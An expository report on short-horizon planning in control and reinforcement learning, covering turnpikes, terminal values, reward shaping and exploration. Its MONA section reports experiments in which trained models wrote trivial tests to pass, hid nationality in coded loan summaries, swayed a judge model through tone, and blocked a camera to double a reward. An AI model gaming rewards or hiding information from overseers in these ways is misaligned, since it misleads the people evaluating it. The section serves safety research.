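In Grüne's example, a quantity x doubles every period unless an agent pushes against it. The agent chooses a push u, which makes the next value 2x + u and incurs a penalty of u². It must keep x between −2 and 2. A *steady state* is a state the agent can remain in by repeating one action. Here that action is u = −x, which incurs a penalty of x² per period. The lowest-penalty steady state is therefore x = 0, where the penalty is zero.

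Suppose x starts at 2. Holding it there costs 4 per period forever. The best plan for an endless future halves x each period, with costs of 9, 2.25, 0.56 and so on, which total 12. So the cost has to rise from 4 to 9 before it falls.

The best plan for 20 periods begins in almost the same way. It takes x from 2 to about 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then keeps it close to 0 for most of the plan. Near the end, the agent stops pushing hard and x grows back to 2, because costs after the plan ends don't count. Only the first five and last five values of x are more than 0.1 from zero, and the same is true of the best plan for 200 periods.

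This is the *turnpike property*. The number of periods the plan spends away from the best steady state stays below a fixed limit, however long the plan is. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name in a 1958 book, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long drive, it is best to join the motorway early and leave it near the destination, even if both involve a detour. According to Grüne, Frank Ramsey had described the same behaviour in 1928.

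The turnpike property makes short plans useful because a short plan differs from an endless one mainly near the short plan's end. An agent that plans again after every step carries out only the beginning of each plan, which leads towards the path that is best in the long run.

In the example, the end of the plan has a small effect on its beginning. The agent pushes slightly too little because it expects to let x grow later, so x settles a little above zero.

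| H | Value at which x settles | Cost per period from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

The myopic agent keeps x at the edge of the permitted range and incurs a loss of 4 in every period. Once H exceeds a few periods, each period added to H roughly halves the distance of x from zero and quarters the loss.

### Saving and consumption

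Grüne's second example is William Brock and Leonard Mirman's 1972 model of economic growth. An economy with capital x produces 5x^0.34. People consume part of this output and keep the rest as capital for the next period. The benefit from consumption is its logarithm, and the planner does not discount future benefits. The best steady state has capital of about 2.234 and consumption of about 4.337 per period.

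With logarithmic benefits, a planner with a given horizon saves the same share of output in every period, so we can calculate exactly where the economy ends up.

| H | Share of output saved | Consumption in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.4% | 4.218 |
| 3 | 31.3% | 4.326 |
| 5 | 33.7% | 4.337 |
| Endless | 34% | 4.337 |

The myopic planner consumes everything in the first period, and the economy produces nothing afterwards. A planner that looks one period further ahead reaches 97 per cent of the best possible consumption, and one with H = 3 comes within 0.3 per cent of it.

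In this economy, too, consumption must fall before it can rise. Suppose the economy has settled at the point the planner with H = 2 reaches, and a new planner starts saving 34 per cent. Consumption falls from 4.22 to 3.73, recovers to 4.12 in the next period and reaches 4.26 in the one after that. The sacrifice is small and brief, so a planner doesn't need to look far ahead to see that it is worthwhile.

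### How to recognise a turnpike

Calculating the best plans for many horizons can suggest that a problem has the turnpike property but cannot prove it. A condition called *strict dissipativity* can. Write c(x, u) for the present cost, x′ for the next state and c* for the cost per period at the best steady state. The condition requires a function S such that, for every state and action,

c(x, u) + S(x) − S(x′) ≥ c* + d(x)

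Here d(x) is zero at the best steady state and grows with the distance from it. The function S can be thought of as the value of a stock. In the growth model, S is about 0.23x, so each unit of capital is worth about 0.23. A planner can consume a lot for one period by running down capital, but the fall in S adds the value of the lost capital to the cost. The condition means that, after this correction, every period away from the best steady state is worse than a period in it.

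For the quantity that doubles, S is −x²/2. The left side of the inequality is then 1.5u² + 2xu + 1.5x², which is at least (5/6)x². Since c* is zero, we can take d(x) = (5/6)x².

If we add up the inequality over a whole plan, all the values of S cancel except the first and the last. The total cost is therefore at least H × c*, plus all the penalties d(x), plus the difference between those two values of S. If S is bounded, that difference is limited however long the plan is. If the agent can also reach the best steady state from anywhere at a limited extra cost, an optimal plan can't contain many periods with a large penalty, because a plan that did would cost more than going to the steady state. This argument gives a loose upper limit on the number of such periods. For the quantity that doubles, the limit is 1,680 periods in which x is more than 0.1 from zero, while the true number is about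 ten. But the limit doesn't depend on H, which is all the turnpike property requires.

Strict dissipativity requires little more than the turnpike property. Grüne reports that, if the agent can steer the system well enough, strict dissipativity holds exactly when the steady state is optimal and the system has a robust form of the turnpike property.

### What the short plans achieve

Grüne proves a limit on how much an agent loses by repeated short plans when a problem has the turnpike property. The proof also requires that the lowest possible cost change only slightly when the starting point moves slightly away from the best steady state. Measure all costs relative to the cost at that steady state. Suppose an agent uses plans of length H for M periods, and a perfect planner then takes over for ever. The total cost is at most

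optimum + M × δ(H)

where δ(H) shrinks towards zero as H grows. Under somewhat stronger conditions it shrinks exponentially fast, as in the two examples.

The proof compares the short plan with the perfect one. If H is long enough, there is a moment when both are close to the best steady state. Up to that moment they must cost almost the same, because otherwise switching the more expensive plan to the cheaper one's route to the steady state would save money. The agent's first step is therefore almost as good as a perfect planner's. The same argument applies to each later step, and the small errors add up to M × δ(H).

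In general, the factor M is unavoidable. With H = 5, the agent that holds back the doubling quantity loses about 0.035 per period forever, which adds up to about 35 over 1,000 periods, compared with 12 for the perfect plan. The average loss is tiny, so whether the result is good enough depends on whether the average or the total matters.

The theorem guarantees that a long enough horizon exists but does not give its length. Grüne's rule of thumb is that the plan should be long enough to find the way to the turnpike. This matters in the original mountain example, where a plan with H = 4 stops just before the prize, however many times the agent repeats it.

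A plan long enough to reach the turnpike can take too long to compute. Grüne gives the example of starting up a combined-cycle power plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. Operators want to reach a given output with as little fuel as possible, but heating the steam too fast damages the walls of the equipment. A plan has to cover at least an hour to reach the turnpike, and the model has about 30 quantities that change over time and 430 constraints, so the plan can't be computed fast enough during start-up.

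Engineers solve this by doing the long planning beforehand. They compute the cheapest start-up for many different initial conditions and store the results. During start-up, the controller follows the stored path that fits the plant's condition. This path serves as the turnpike, so a controller that starts close to it needs to plan only a few minutes ahead, not to the end of the start-up.

The best long-run behaviour may also change with time. For example, the cheapest way to heat a building depends on the weather and on when people use the rooms. In such cases, Grüne replaces the best steady state with a best path through time. If good plans stay close to this path for most of their length, repeated short plans again come close to the best result.

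### When the best behaviour is a cycle

When the best behaviour alternates between states, a longer horizon can be worse than a shorter one. Suppose a landowner rents out a field for 0.5 units per season. The landowner could instead end the lease permanently and farm the field, paying 1 unit to sow in one season and earning 3 from the harvest in the next. Farming nets an average of 1 unit per season, twice the rent. Once the lease has ended, a season without sowing or harvesting brings in nothing.

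With H = 2, sowing now yields −1 + 3 = 2 and renting yields 1, so the landowner sows. With H = 3, sowing now still yields 2, because a second harvest would come too late to count. Renting for one more season and then sowing yields 0.5 − 1 + 3 = 2.5. The landowner therefore rents out the field again, faces the same choice next season, and never starts farming.

The same thing happens with every odd horizon above 1. With H = 101, sowing now yields 100 and waiting one season yields 100.5, so a landowner who looks 101 seasons ahead waits every season and earns 0.5 per season for ever. One who looks two seasons ahead earns an average of 1. Every even horizon leads to farming, but an odd horizon leaves one season over, and the landowner always plans to spend it waiting in the present season.

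Carrying out two steps of each plan solves this problem, because the landowner then sows in the second season and continues the cycle from there. In general, the number of steps should match the length of the cycle, which the planner may not know.

Giving later seasons less weight can also solve the problem. If the weights fall in equal steps, then with H = 5 they are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Sowing now is worth −1 + 2.4 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 2, and renting for one more season first is worth 1.7. The landowner sows, because whether the last season fits the cycle now matters little. With weights like these, the landowner farms whenever the plan covers four or more seasons.

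An ordinary discount factor has a similar effect if the horizon is long enough. With γ = 0.9, all odd horizons from 9 upwards lead to farming. But γ also changes what the landowner prefers. If γ is below 0.6, even a landowner with an endless horizon would rather keep the rent than pay for the first sowing. Grüne notes that mathematicians have extended parts of turnpike theory to problems with an optimal cycle and proved similar results for discounted costs.

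## Adding an estimate of the future to a short plan

When long plans are impractical, an agent can make short ones and add an estimate of what the state at the end of the plan is worth, called the *terminal value*. Chess players do much the same when they look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting position.

Let U(s) be the estimate for state s. A plan of H periods that brings the rewards r₀, r₁ and so on, and ends in state s_H, gets the score

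r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H U(s_H)

On the mountain with γ = 0.9, even a climber with H = 1 sets off if the plan uses the values in the first section's table as its estimate of the future, because climbing from the base then scores 4.976 and staying scores about 4.48.

If U is the exact value function, repeated short plans are optimal for every H. With H = 1, the score is the expression maximised in Bellman's equation, so the highest-scoring action is optimal. For H = 2, replacing the value of the next state with its own Bellman expression gives two rewards plus the value of the state after them. Repeating the substitution covers any H. But anyone who has the exact value function has already solved the problem, so in practice we need to know how much reward we lose by using an inexact estimate.

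### How much an error can cost

Suppose U is wrong by at most ε in every state. With receding-horizon planning, the agent then loses at most

2γ^H ε / (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward, compared with the best policy.

The estimate has weight γ^H in the score, so the agent misjudges each first step by at most γ^H ε. At worst, it overrates the step it takes and underrates the best step, both by that amount, so a single choice loses at most 2γ^H ε. The agent makes such a choice every period, so its total discounted loss is at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

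For H = 1, no smaller limit holds in every problem. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can either stay where it is, with a reward of −0.18 per period, or leave for another place and receive 0 from then on. Leaving is best, so both places have a true value of 0. If the estimate is 0.1 too high for the present place and 0.1 too low for the other, both actions score −0.09, so the agent may stay. Staying for ever loses 1.8, which equals the limit.

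An agent without an estimate may need a very long plan. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the value of a state lies between 0 and 100. Leaving out the estimate means setting U = 0, which may be wrong by as much as 100. The formula then guarantees a loss of at most 1, or 1 per cent of the largest possible value, only if H is at least 986.

| Largest error of the estimate, as a share of the largest possible value | H that guarantees a loss within 1% of that value |
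|---|---|
| 100% (no estimate) | 986 |
| 10% | 757 |
| 1% | 528 |
| 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 69 |
| 0.005% | 1 |

Halving the error shortens the required plan by about 69 periods. If rewards are never negative, an agent that ignores everything after its plan ends can underrate its options but never overrate them. This removes the factor of 2 and shortens the required plan from 986 periods to 917.

These horizons cover the worst case. On the mountain, a climber with H = 1 only compares neighbouring states, so an estimate that is 50 too high in every state does no harm. The choice depends on how much the estimate rises from one state to the next. For the first stage it must rise by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The true values rise by 1.664, but a fairly small error can make the rise too small. If the climber estimates camp 1 at 6 instead of 6.64, climbing scores 4.4 and staying scores 4.48,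 so the climber never leaves.

Overrating a place along the way can be worse. Suppose the climber values camp 2 at 15 instead of 9.6 and has every other value right. With H = 1, staying at camp 2 scores 13.5 and going on scores 9.6, so the climber goes up to camp 2 and stops there for good, wasting 3 units of effort.

Looking slightly further ahead doesn't help. With H = 2 the climber gets stuck at camp 1, and with any H from 3 to 7 they never leave the base. The inflated value of reaching camp 2 is the same whenever they arrive within the plan, and later effort counts for less, so the plan that looks best is to arrive in the last period. Each time the climber makes a new plan, they postpone the arrival again. At H = 8, discounting shrinks the inflated value enough that the climber goes straight to the summit.

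### Terminal costs and constraints

Control engineers minimise costs, so they add a terminal cost. In the previous section's example, the quantity x doubles every period unless an agent applies an opposing push u, at a cost of u². The exact remaining cost from x is 3x², or 12 from x = 2. Suppose an agent with H = 1 uses ax² as its terminal cost. It then chooses u to minimise u² + a(2x + u)², which makes the next value of x equal to 2x/(1 + a).

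| Terminal cost | Next value of x | Total cost from x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | x | unlimited |
| 1.5x² | 0.8x | 16 |
| 2x² | 0.67x | 12.8 |
| 3x² (exact) | 0.5x | 12 |
| 6x² | 0.29x | 12.8 |
| Plan must end at 0 | 0 | 16 |

If the estimate is either double or two-thirds of the true value, the agent's total loss is only 7 per cent above the minimum. If it is only a third of the true value, the agent holds x at 2 and keeps incurring losses forever.

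Grüne gives a condition that makes a terminal cost F safe. There must be a known way of acting that, in every period, lowers F by at least that period's cost and keeps the system where F applies. The agent can then extend any plan by one period without raising its total, because F falls by at least the cost of the extra period. After each step, the agent could finish its old plan and add one such period, so the total of its best plan falls by at least the cost it has just incurred. By the previous section's argument with α = 1, the costs the agent incurs never add up to more than the total of its first plan.

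In the example, ax² meets this condition exactly when a is at least 3, which means that the terminal cost doesn't understate the true remaining cost. The entries for 1.5x² and 2x² show that a terminal cost can work without meeting the condition. (Grüne's theorem also assumes that every state away from the target has a positive cost, which isn't so here, but the limit on the total doesn't need that assumption.)

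Engineers can often find such an F only near the target. They then add a *terminal constraint*, which requires every plan to end in the region where F applies. In the simplest version, every plan must end at the target itself, as in the table's last row.

A terminal constraint can shorten the horizon an agent needs. On the mountain with living costs of 4 per period, the climber needed H = 7 to set off. If every plan has to end at the summit, H = 4 is enough. With H = 3, no plan from the base can reach the summit, so the method works only from camp 1 upwards. The constraint also makes the climber head for the summit whether or not it is worth reaching. On the original mountain, a climber with H = 4 and this constraint would use 10 units of effort to gain a prize of 5.

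In other problems, requiring the plan to end at the target means that the horizon must be longer. In one version of Grüne's car example, the car needs 16 periods to drive around the mountains because of the speed limit, so the plan has to cover 16 periods. Without the end-point requirement, the car arrives with H = 11.

The constraint can also make the agent hurry. Grüne considers an agent that moves a quantity x towards zero by adding a push u each period. With H = 2 and a cost of x² + u² per period, requiring each plan to end at zero gives a total cost of 1.625x², close to the optimum of 1.618x². If the cost per period is x² + u⁴, the same agent starting from 20 incurs a total of about 11,240, although the optimum is at most 1,726. It plans to reach zero in two pushes of about 10, and the first push alone adds about 10,000. It then plans again from about 10, but it has already incurred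 most of the cost. The excess disappears as H grows.

Grüne remarks that industry hardly ever uses terminal conditions, partly because finding F takes extra analysis. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, study an easier way to get an estimate. The engineer takes a simple controller known to work near the target, simulates it for M periods from the end of the plan, and uses the simulated cost as the terminal cost. Simulating a fixed rule takes far less computing than searching for the best plan over the same periods.

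Suppose the simple controller works from every starting state and lets the cost rise to at most three times its starting level, and that this limit then halves every period. The previous section's test required H = 11 in this case. By Köhler and Allgöwer's formula, H = 7 is enough with M = 2, H = 2 with M = 3, and H = 1 with M = 4.

In the mountain example, suppose the simple rule is "keep climbing". A climber with H = 1 and M = 4 compares climbing now with waiting one period, and simulates four periods of climbing after each. Only climbing now reaches the prize in time, so the climber sets off. The calculation still covers five periods, but it compares two courses of action instead of all 32 sequences of climbing and waiting.

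### A price for what is left at the end

When there is no target, a planner can instead assign a value to whatever remains when the plan ends. In the previous section's growth model, a planner with H = 2 saved too little because it placed no value on capital left over at the end. At the best steady state, a unit of capital is worth about 0.23, the same as one more unit of consumption. If the same planner gives leftover capital this value, the economy settles exactly at the best steady state, with consumption of 4.337 per period instead of 4.218.

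A fixed price is accurate only near the steady state. With H = 1, the planner consumes 4.337 in every period, however much the economy owns. If capital starts at 2, slightly below its best level of 2.234, it falls by about 0.01 in the first period, then faster, until none is left. Capital is worth more than 0.23 when it is scarce, and a planner who looks one period further ahead accounts for enough of this to start saving.

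*On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* (Breiten and Pfeiffer, 2018) analyses this kind of price for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The growth model does not have this form. The paper takes the price from the best steady state and proves that the difference between the repeated short plans and the exact solution shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. The proof requires the agent to follow each plan for some minimum time before planning again.

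### Estimates learned from experience

A program can also learn its terminal values. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated agents that have to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. A "shield" overrides any action proposed by an agent's learned policy if the agent might be unable to recover safely afterwards. Earlier shields of this type followed a fixed emergency rule, such as braking to a halt. The new one searches for the plan with the highest reward over the next few steps plus the agent's learned estimate of the reward that follows.

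In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the plan, but one leads into a puddle further on. The learned estimate lets the planner choose the dry route. A bad estimate could send the agent through the puddle, but not into the obstacle, because the planner considers only states from which the emergency rule still works.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss from these recovery plans shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer, as we would expect from the factor γ^H. In 13 test tasks, their agents triggered the shield 76 per cent less often than the next best method, an earlier shield, and earned 29 per cent more reward. The earlier shield uses neither a planner nor an estimate, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the learned estimate contributed.

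An agent can learn a good estimate from experience only for places it has been to. A climber who has never reached the summit has no record of the prize to learn from, which is a problem of exploration.

### Putting the estimate into the reward

A designer can also change the rewards instead of the plan, so that progress is rewarded immediately. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. Suppose the climber receives a bonus of 3 on every arrival at camp 1 and can walk back down without effort. With γ = 0.9, going up and down for ever brings 2 units every second period, worth about 10.5 in total. Climbing to the summit is worth 4.976 + 3, or about 8, so the best policy is now to walk up and down.

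In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. To pay 3 for reaching camp 1 when the base has a potential of 0, the designer sets Φ at camp 1 to 3/0.9, or 3.33. Walking back down then incurs a charge of 3.33 one period later, which is worth exactly 3 at the start, so the round trip gains nothing.

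The same cancellation happens on every path. When we add up the extra rewards with their discounts, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first state's. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays as it was. (The potentials must not grow without limit, and if the problem ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.)

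If the potential is the value function, myopic choice becomes optimal. The shaped reward is then

r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

By Bellman's equation, this score is zero for a best action and negative for any other. On the mountain with γ = 0.9, climbing the first stage scores −1 + 0.9 × 6.64 − 4.976 = 0, and staying at the base scores 0.9 × 4.976 − 4.976, or about −0.50. At camp 3, climbing again scores 0 and staying scores −1.4.

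For an agent with a limited horizon, shaping and terminal values are the same method. Over a plan of H periods, the shaping rewards add up to γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every plan that starts in s₀, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses. The first term is a terminal value with U = Φ.

This also limits what the 1999 result guarantees. An agent that counts the whole future has the same best policy whatever the potential is, so a bad potential can at most slow its learning. With a short horizon, a bad potential does the same damage as a bad terminal value. Potentials of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, from the base to the summit, are enough to get a myopic climber to the top whether or not there is a prize.

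### Using a backlog to represent the future

In some problems, the agent can estimate future demands from a quantity it already observes. Suppose a computer receives one job per period and can process two jobs in each period it runs. Electricity for each run costs 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the operator learns the price just before deciding whether to run. An operator who minimises only the present bill never runs the computer, so the backlog grows for ever. The lowest average cost of keeping up with the jobs is 0.5 per period, achieved by running only when electricity is cheap.

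*Drift-plus-penalty* control, which the engineer Michael Neely developed, balances the bill against the backlog Q. In each period the operator picks the action that minimises

W × (present cost) − Q × (jobs processed)

W is a fixed weight that engineers usually call V, but V already stands for the value function in this report. The computer should therefore run if 2Q is greater than W times the price. With W = 10, it runs on cheap electricity when the backlog exceeds 5 and on expensive electricity only when the backlog exceeds 15. The operator doesn't need a forecast or even the probabilities of the two prices.

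| W | Average cost per period | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 100.5 |

The cost in this example exceeds 0.5 by 1/(2W + 2), so a larger W brings it closer to 0.5, but the backlog grows in proportion to W.

The general proof measures the backlog by Q²/2. In one period, this measure rises by at most K + Q × (jobs arriving − jobs processed), where K is a constant. The operator's rule minimises W times the cost plus this limit, so this total is no higher than it would be if the operator ran only when electricity is cheap. Under that policy, as many jobs leave as arrive on average, and the cost averages 0.5. Under the operator's rule, W times the cost plus the rise in Q²/2 therefore averages at most K + 0.5W. Since Q²/2 can never fall below zero, its average change cannot be negative in the long run, so the average cost is at most 0.5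 + K/W. Here K is 2.5, so for W = 10 the proof guarantees an average cost of at most 0.75. The actual average is 0.545.

A large backlog makes the operator accept a cost now for a benefit later, as a terminal value would. This works because every run of the computer reduces the backlog immediately. The mountain has no similar quantity that every stage of the climb reduces. If we treat the uncollected prize as a backlog, the first three stages don't reduce it, so a rule that rewards only immediate reductions still keeps the climber at the base.

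### MONA: an overseer's judgement as the estimate

The methods above allow for errors in the estimate but assume that the rewards are right, and with AI systems the rewards may be wrong too. A system that learns by trial and error can earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Some hacks take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a program that writes its own tests can first write easy ones and then pass them with poor code.

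*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the incentive for such plans, even if nobody would recognise them as bad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to take a step partly because of the rewards that later steps bring. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it learns only from the step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This amounts to choosing with H = 1 and letting the overseer supply the terminal value.

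The overseer has to judge a step without seeing its actual consequences. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah let the overseer use the system's own explanations, a prediction market or thousands of hours of research. The system should then learn only long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer.

If the overseer's judgement equals the exact value of the next state, MONA finds the best policy, as explained at the start of this section. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the overseer uses the values that an expert's policy would achieve, the system does at least as well as the expert. Because it improves on the expert by a single step, it can correct one missing step in the expert's route, but not two in a row. Suppose an expert on the mountain always stays at the base but would climb from any of the camps. Camp 1 is then worth 6.64, so climbing from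 the base scores 4.976 and the system climbs. If the expert would also stay at camp 1, that camp is worth 0, so climbing from the base scores −1 and the system stays.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. The first two use Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each. In one, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. It earns a reward for tests that are valid and correct, even if they don't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did poorly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers told the model at the outset to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

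In the other two-step environment, the model summarises a loan application and then decides on it from the summary alone. The model is penalised for mentioning the applicant's nationality, but in the invented data nationality predicts the right decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly without mentioning nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, it scored roughly 70 per cent, which is what is possible without nationality. The penalty probably did not teach the model to hide the information, because it still used the coded descriptions in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

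The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for double the reward. The researchers used the values of the intended policy as the overseer's judgement. With H = 1, the agent behaved as intended, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera.

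When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's values, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This fits the error bound, in which a longer plan reduces the effect of a bad estimate. But a longer plan also relies more on the environment's reward, which is the part the agent can exploit. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without hacking.

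MONA stopped working in the loan environment when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. In that test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the copy's success determined the approval. The summarising model learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA reduces performance because a system trained with it will not discover good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for present systems, whose failures people can still mostly detect and correct. They intend it for much more capable systems.

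MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that only lists the expected answers to the tests, and any system has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. The method does not entirely rule out longer hacks either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to a human, or that a system might pursue goals that its training did not reward.

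*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer's judgement is itself learned. It starts from data that the original researchers released for the grid environment. There, an agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath did not repeat these training runs, so the agreement with the original paper is not independent evidence.

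Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best of these runs showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

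## Finding the path by trial and error

The climbers so far planned with a description of the mountain, even if it was sometimes wrong. An agent that learns by trial and error starts without one and finds out what an action does only by taking it.

Researchers often illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Mountain Car. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. In the usual version, full throttle pushes only two fifths as hard as gravity pulls on the steepest part of the slope. The car has to drive away from the goal first, up the opposite hill, and gain speed on the way down.

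The program receives a reward of −1 each period until the car reaches the top. Before then, a program that drives correctly gets the same rewards as one that leaves the car standing still, so the rewards don't reflect progress. Random driving seldom succeeds, because pushes to the left and right mostly cancel out. To build up speed, the program has to push the car the same way for many periods in a row and change direction at the right moments.

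### Why random steps can take so long

Suppose an agent moves along a chain of n steps, with a reward only at the end. Each action either moves it one step forward or sends it back to the start. If it chooses between the two at random, the probability that n choices in a row all go forward is 1/2^n, and it needs 2^(n+1) − 2 choices on average to reach the end for the first time.

This growth depends on what a wrong step does. The table gives the average number of random steps needed for three kinds of chain.

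| Length n | Wrong step returns to the start | Wrong step goes back one place | Wrong step changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 110 | 20 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 420 | 40 |
| 50 | about 2.3 × 10^15 | 2,550 | 100 |

The original mountain belongs in the last column, because a climber who stays at a camp loses no height. A climber who tossed a coin each period would reach the summit after eight periods on average. An unrewarding stretch is much harder to cross by chance if mistakes undo earlier progress.

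Learning programs usually act only partly at random. A common method, *ε-greedy exploration*, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This can be worse than tossing a coin if the estimates favour the wrong action. Suppose that returning to the start of the chain brings a small reward, and the program has learned to give that action the higher estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it steps forward with probability 0.05, so the chance of ten forward steps in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion.

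### The myopic exploration gap

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure of how hard a problem is for programs that explore like this. The paper calls such exploration *myopic* because the program adds random actions to its current policy without planning to visit unfamiliar places, not because it chooses with H = 1.

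Suppose some policy would earn D more per attempt than the one the program currently rates best. To learn this, the program needs enough experience of the states each policy visits. Let c be the smallest number such that neither policy takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring program does. The *myopic exploration gap* is the largest value of D/√c among all better policies. It is large if random deviations from the current policy often lead to something much better.

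Dann and colleagues prove that the number of attempts in which the program still prefers a bad policy is at most proportional to 1/gap², apart from factors for the size of the problem. They also construct problems in which the program needs about that many. In the ten-step chain with ε = 0.1 and a final reward of 1, D is 1 and c is 20^10 if we ignore the small reward for going back. So 1/gap² is about 10 trillion, which agrees with the chance calculated above.

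Rewards along the way can make the gap much larger. In one example, an agent has 13 steps to cross a grid, with none to spare for a detour. The grid may also contain breadcrumbs, each worth a small reward. If the agent makes any particular exploratory move with probability 0.05 and only the goal brings a reward, 1/gap² can be about 3 × 10^17. With a breadcrumb every three steps along the right path, it is at most about 5.4 million, because the agent never needs more than three lucky moves in a row to reach the next reward.

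If the intermediate rewards lead into a corner away from the goal, the agent quickly learns to follow them and gets stuck. It then needs a long run of lucky moves to reach the goal, just as it would without those rewards.

### Why shaping may not help exploration

The previous section described a form of reward shaping that keeps the ranking of policies unchanged and can make myopic choice optimal. Dann and colleagues show that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, this shaping does not change the myopic exploration gap, so by that measure it does not make the path easier to find. The gap depends on the differences between policies' total rewards and on how often the agent visits each state, and shaping changes neither.

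In their example, an agent moves through a tree by repeatedly choosing between two branches, and only one sequence of choices leads to a prize of 1. The shaped version gives the 1 immediately for the first correct choice and takes it away if the agent later leaves the correct path. An agent that knows these rewards can plan with H = 1, taking the 1 and then staying on the correct path to keep it.

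A learning program isn't given the rewards in advance, so its success depends on its initial estimates for untested actions. Suppose the tree has 20 levels, ε is 0.1, and the program starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. Each wrong turn then reduces its reward by 1 and makes the untested branch look better, so it tries that branch next time. Finding the whole path takes on the order of 200 attempts.

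If the program instead starts with an estimate of −1 for every action, a wrong turn looks no worse than the untested branch. The program then has to find the rest of the path by luck, which takes at least about 262,000 attempts. Without shaping, the search takes exponentially long even with a starting estimate of 0, because no estimate changes until the program finds the prize.

Shaping helps in this example because it makes a starting estimate of 0 optimistic. The same optimism helps in Mountain Car, where all true values are negative. If the estimates start at 0, what the program has tried looks worse than what it hasn't, so it keeps trying new things even if it never deliberately takes a random action.

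### Exploring on purpose

*R-MAX*, an algorithm for *directed exploration*, uses such optimism systematically. It assumes that every action it hasn't tried enough leads to the highest possible reward. Planning on this assumption leads it to try unfamiliar actions, and it then replaces the assumption with what it observes. If outcomes involve no chance, one try of each action is enough.

On the mountain, such an agent tries climbing from the base and finds that it takes 1 unit of effort. It hasn't yet tried climbing from camp 1, so it still expects a large reward there and goes on. Even if it also tests staying put once at each place, it reaches the summit within eight periods. If there were no prize at the top, it would waste 10 units of effort once and then stay down.

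*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives an upper limit of about S × A × T steps for R-MAX in problems without chance, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of periods in each attempt. Each attempt either tries an action for the first time in some state or follows a plan at least as good as the best policy, and there are only S × A combinations of state and action to try. For the 50-step chain on which a wrong step returns to the start, this gives about 5,000 steps instead of 2.3 × 10^15.

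But directed exploration avoids an exponential number of attempts only if the number of states is manageable. The chain has about as many states as steps, while a tree with 20 levels has more than a million states. If the prize could be at the end of any branch, with nothing to indicate which, no method can reliably find it without trying many branches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning method, there is a problem with no randomness in which the method must try about half of all possible action sequences to have a 50% chance of finding the best policy.

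Directed exploration is also difficult to combine with large neural networks. Dann and colleagues note that the known methods with strong guarantees require solving very hard optimisation problems or sampling from complicated distributions. Random exploration is simple and works well on many problems, so it remains popular.

### When random play is a good guide

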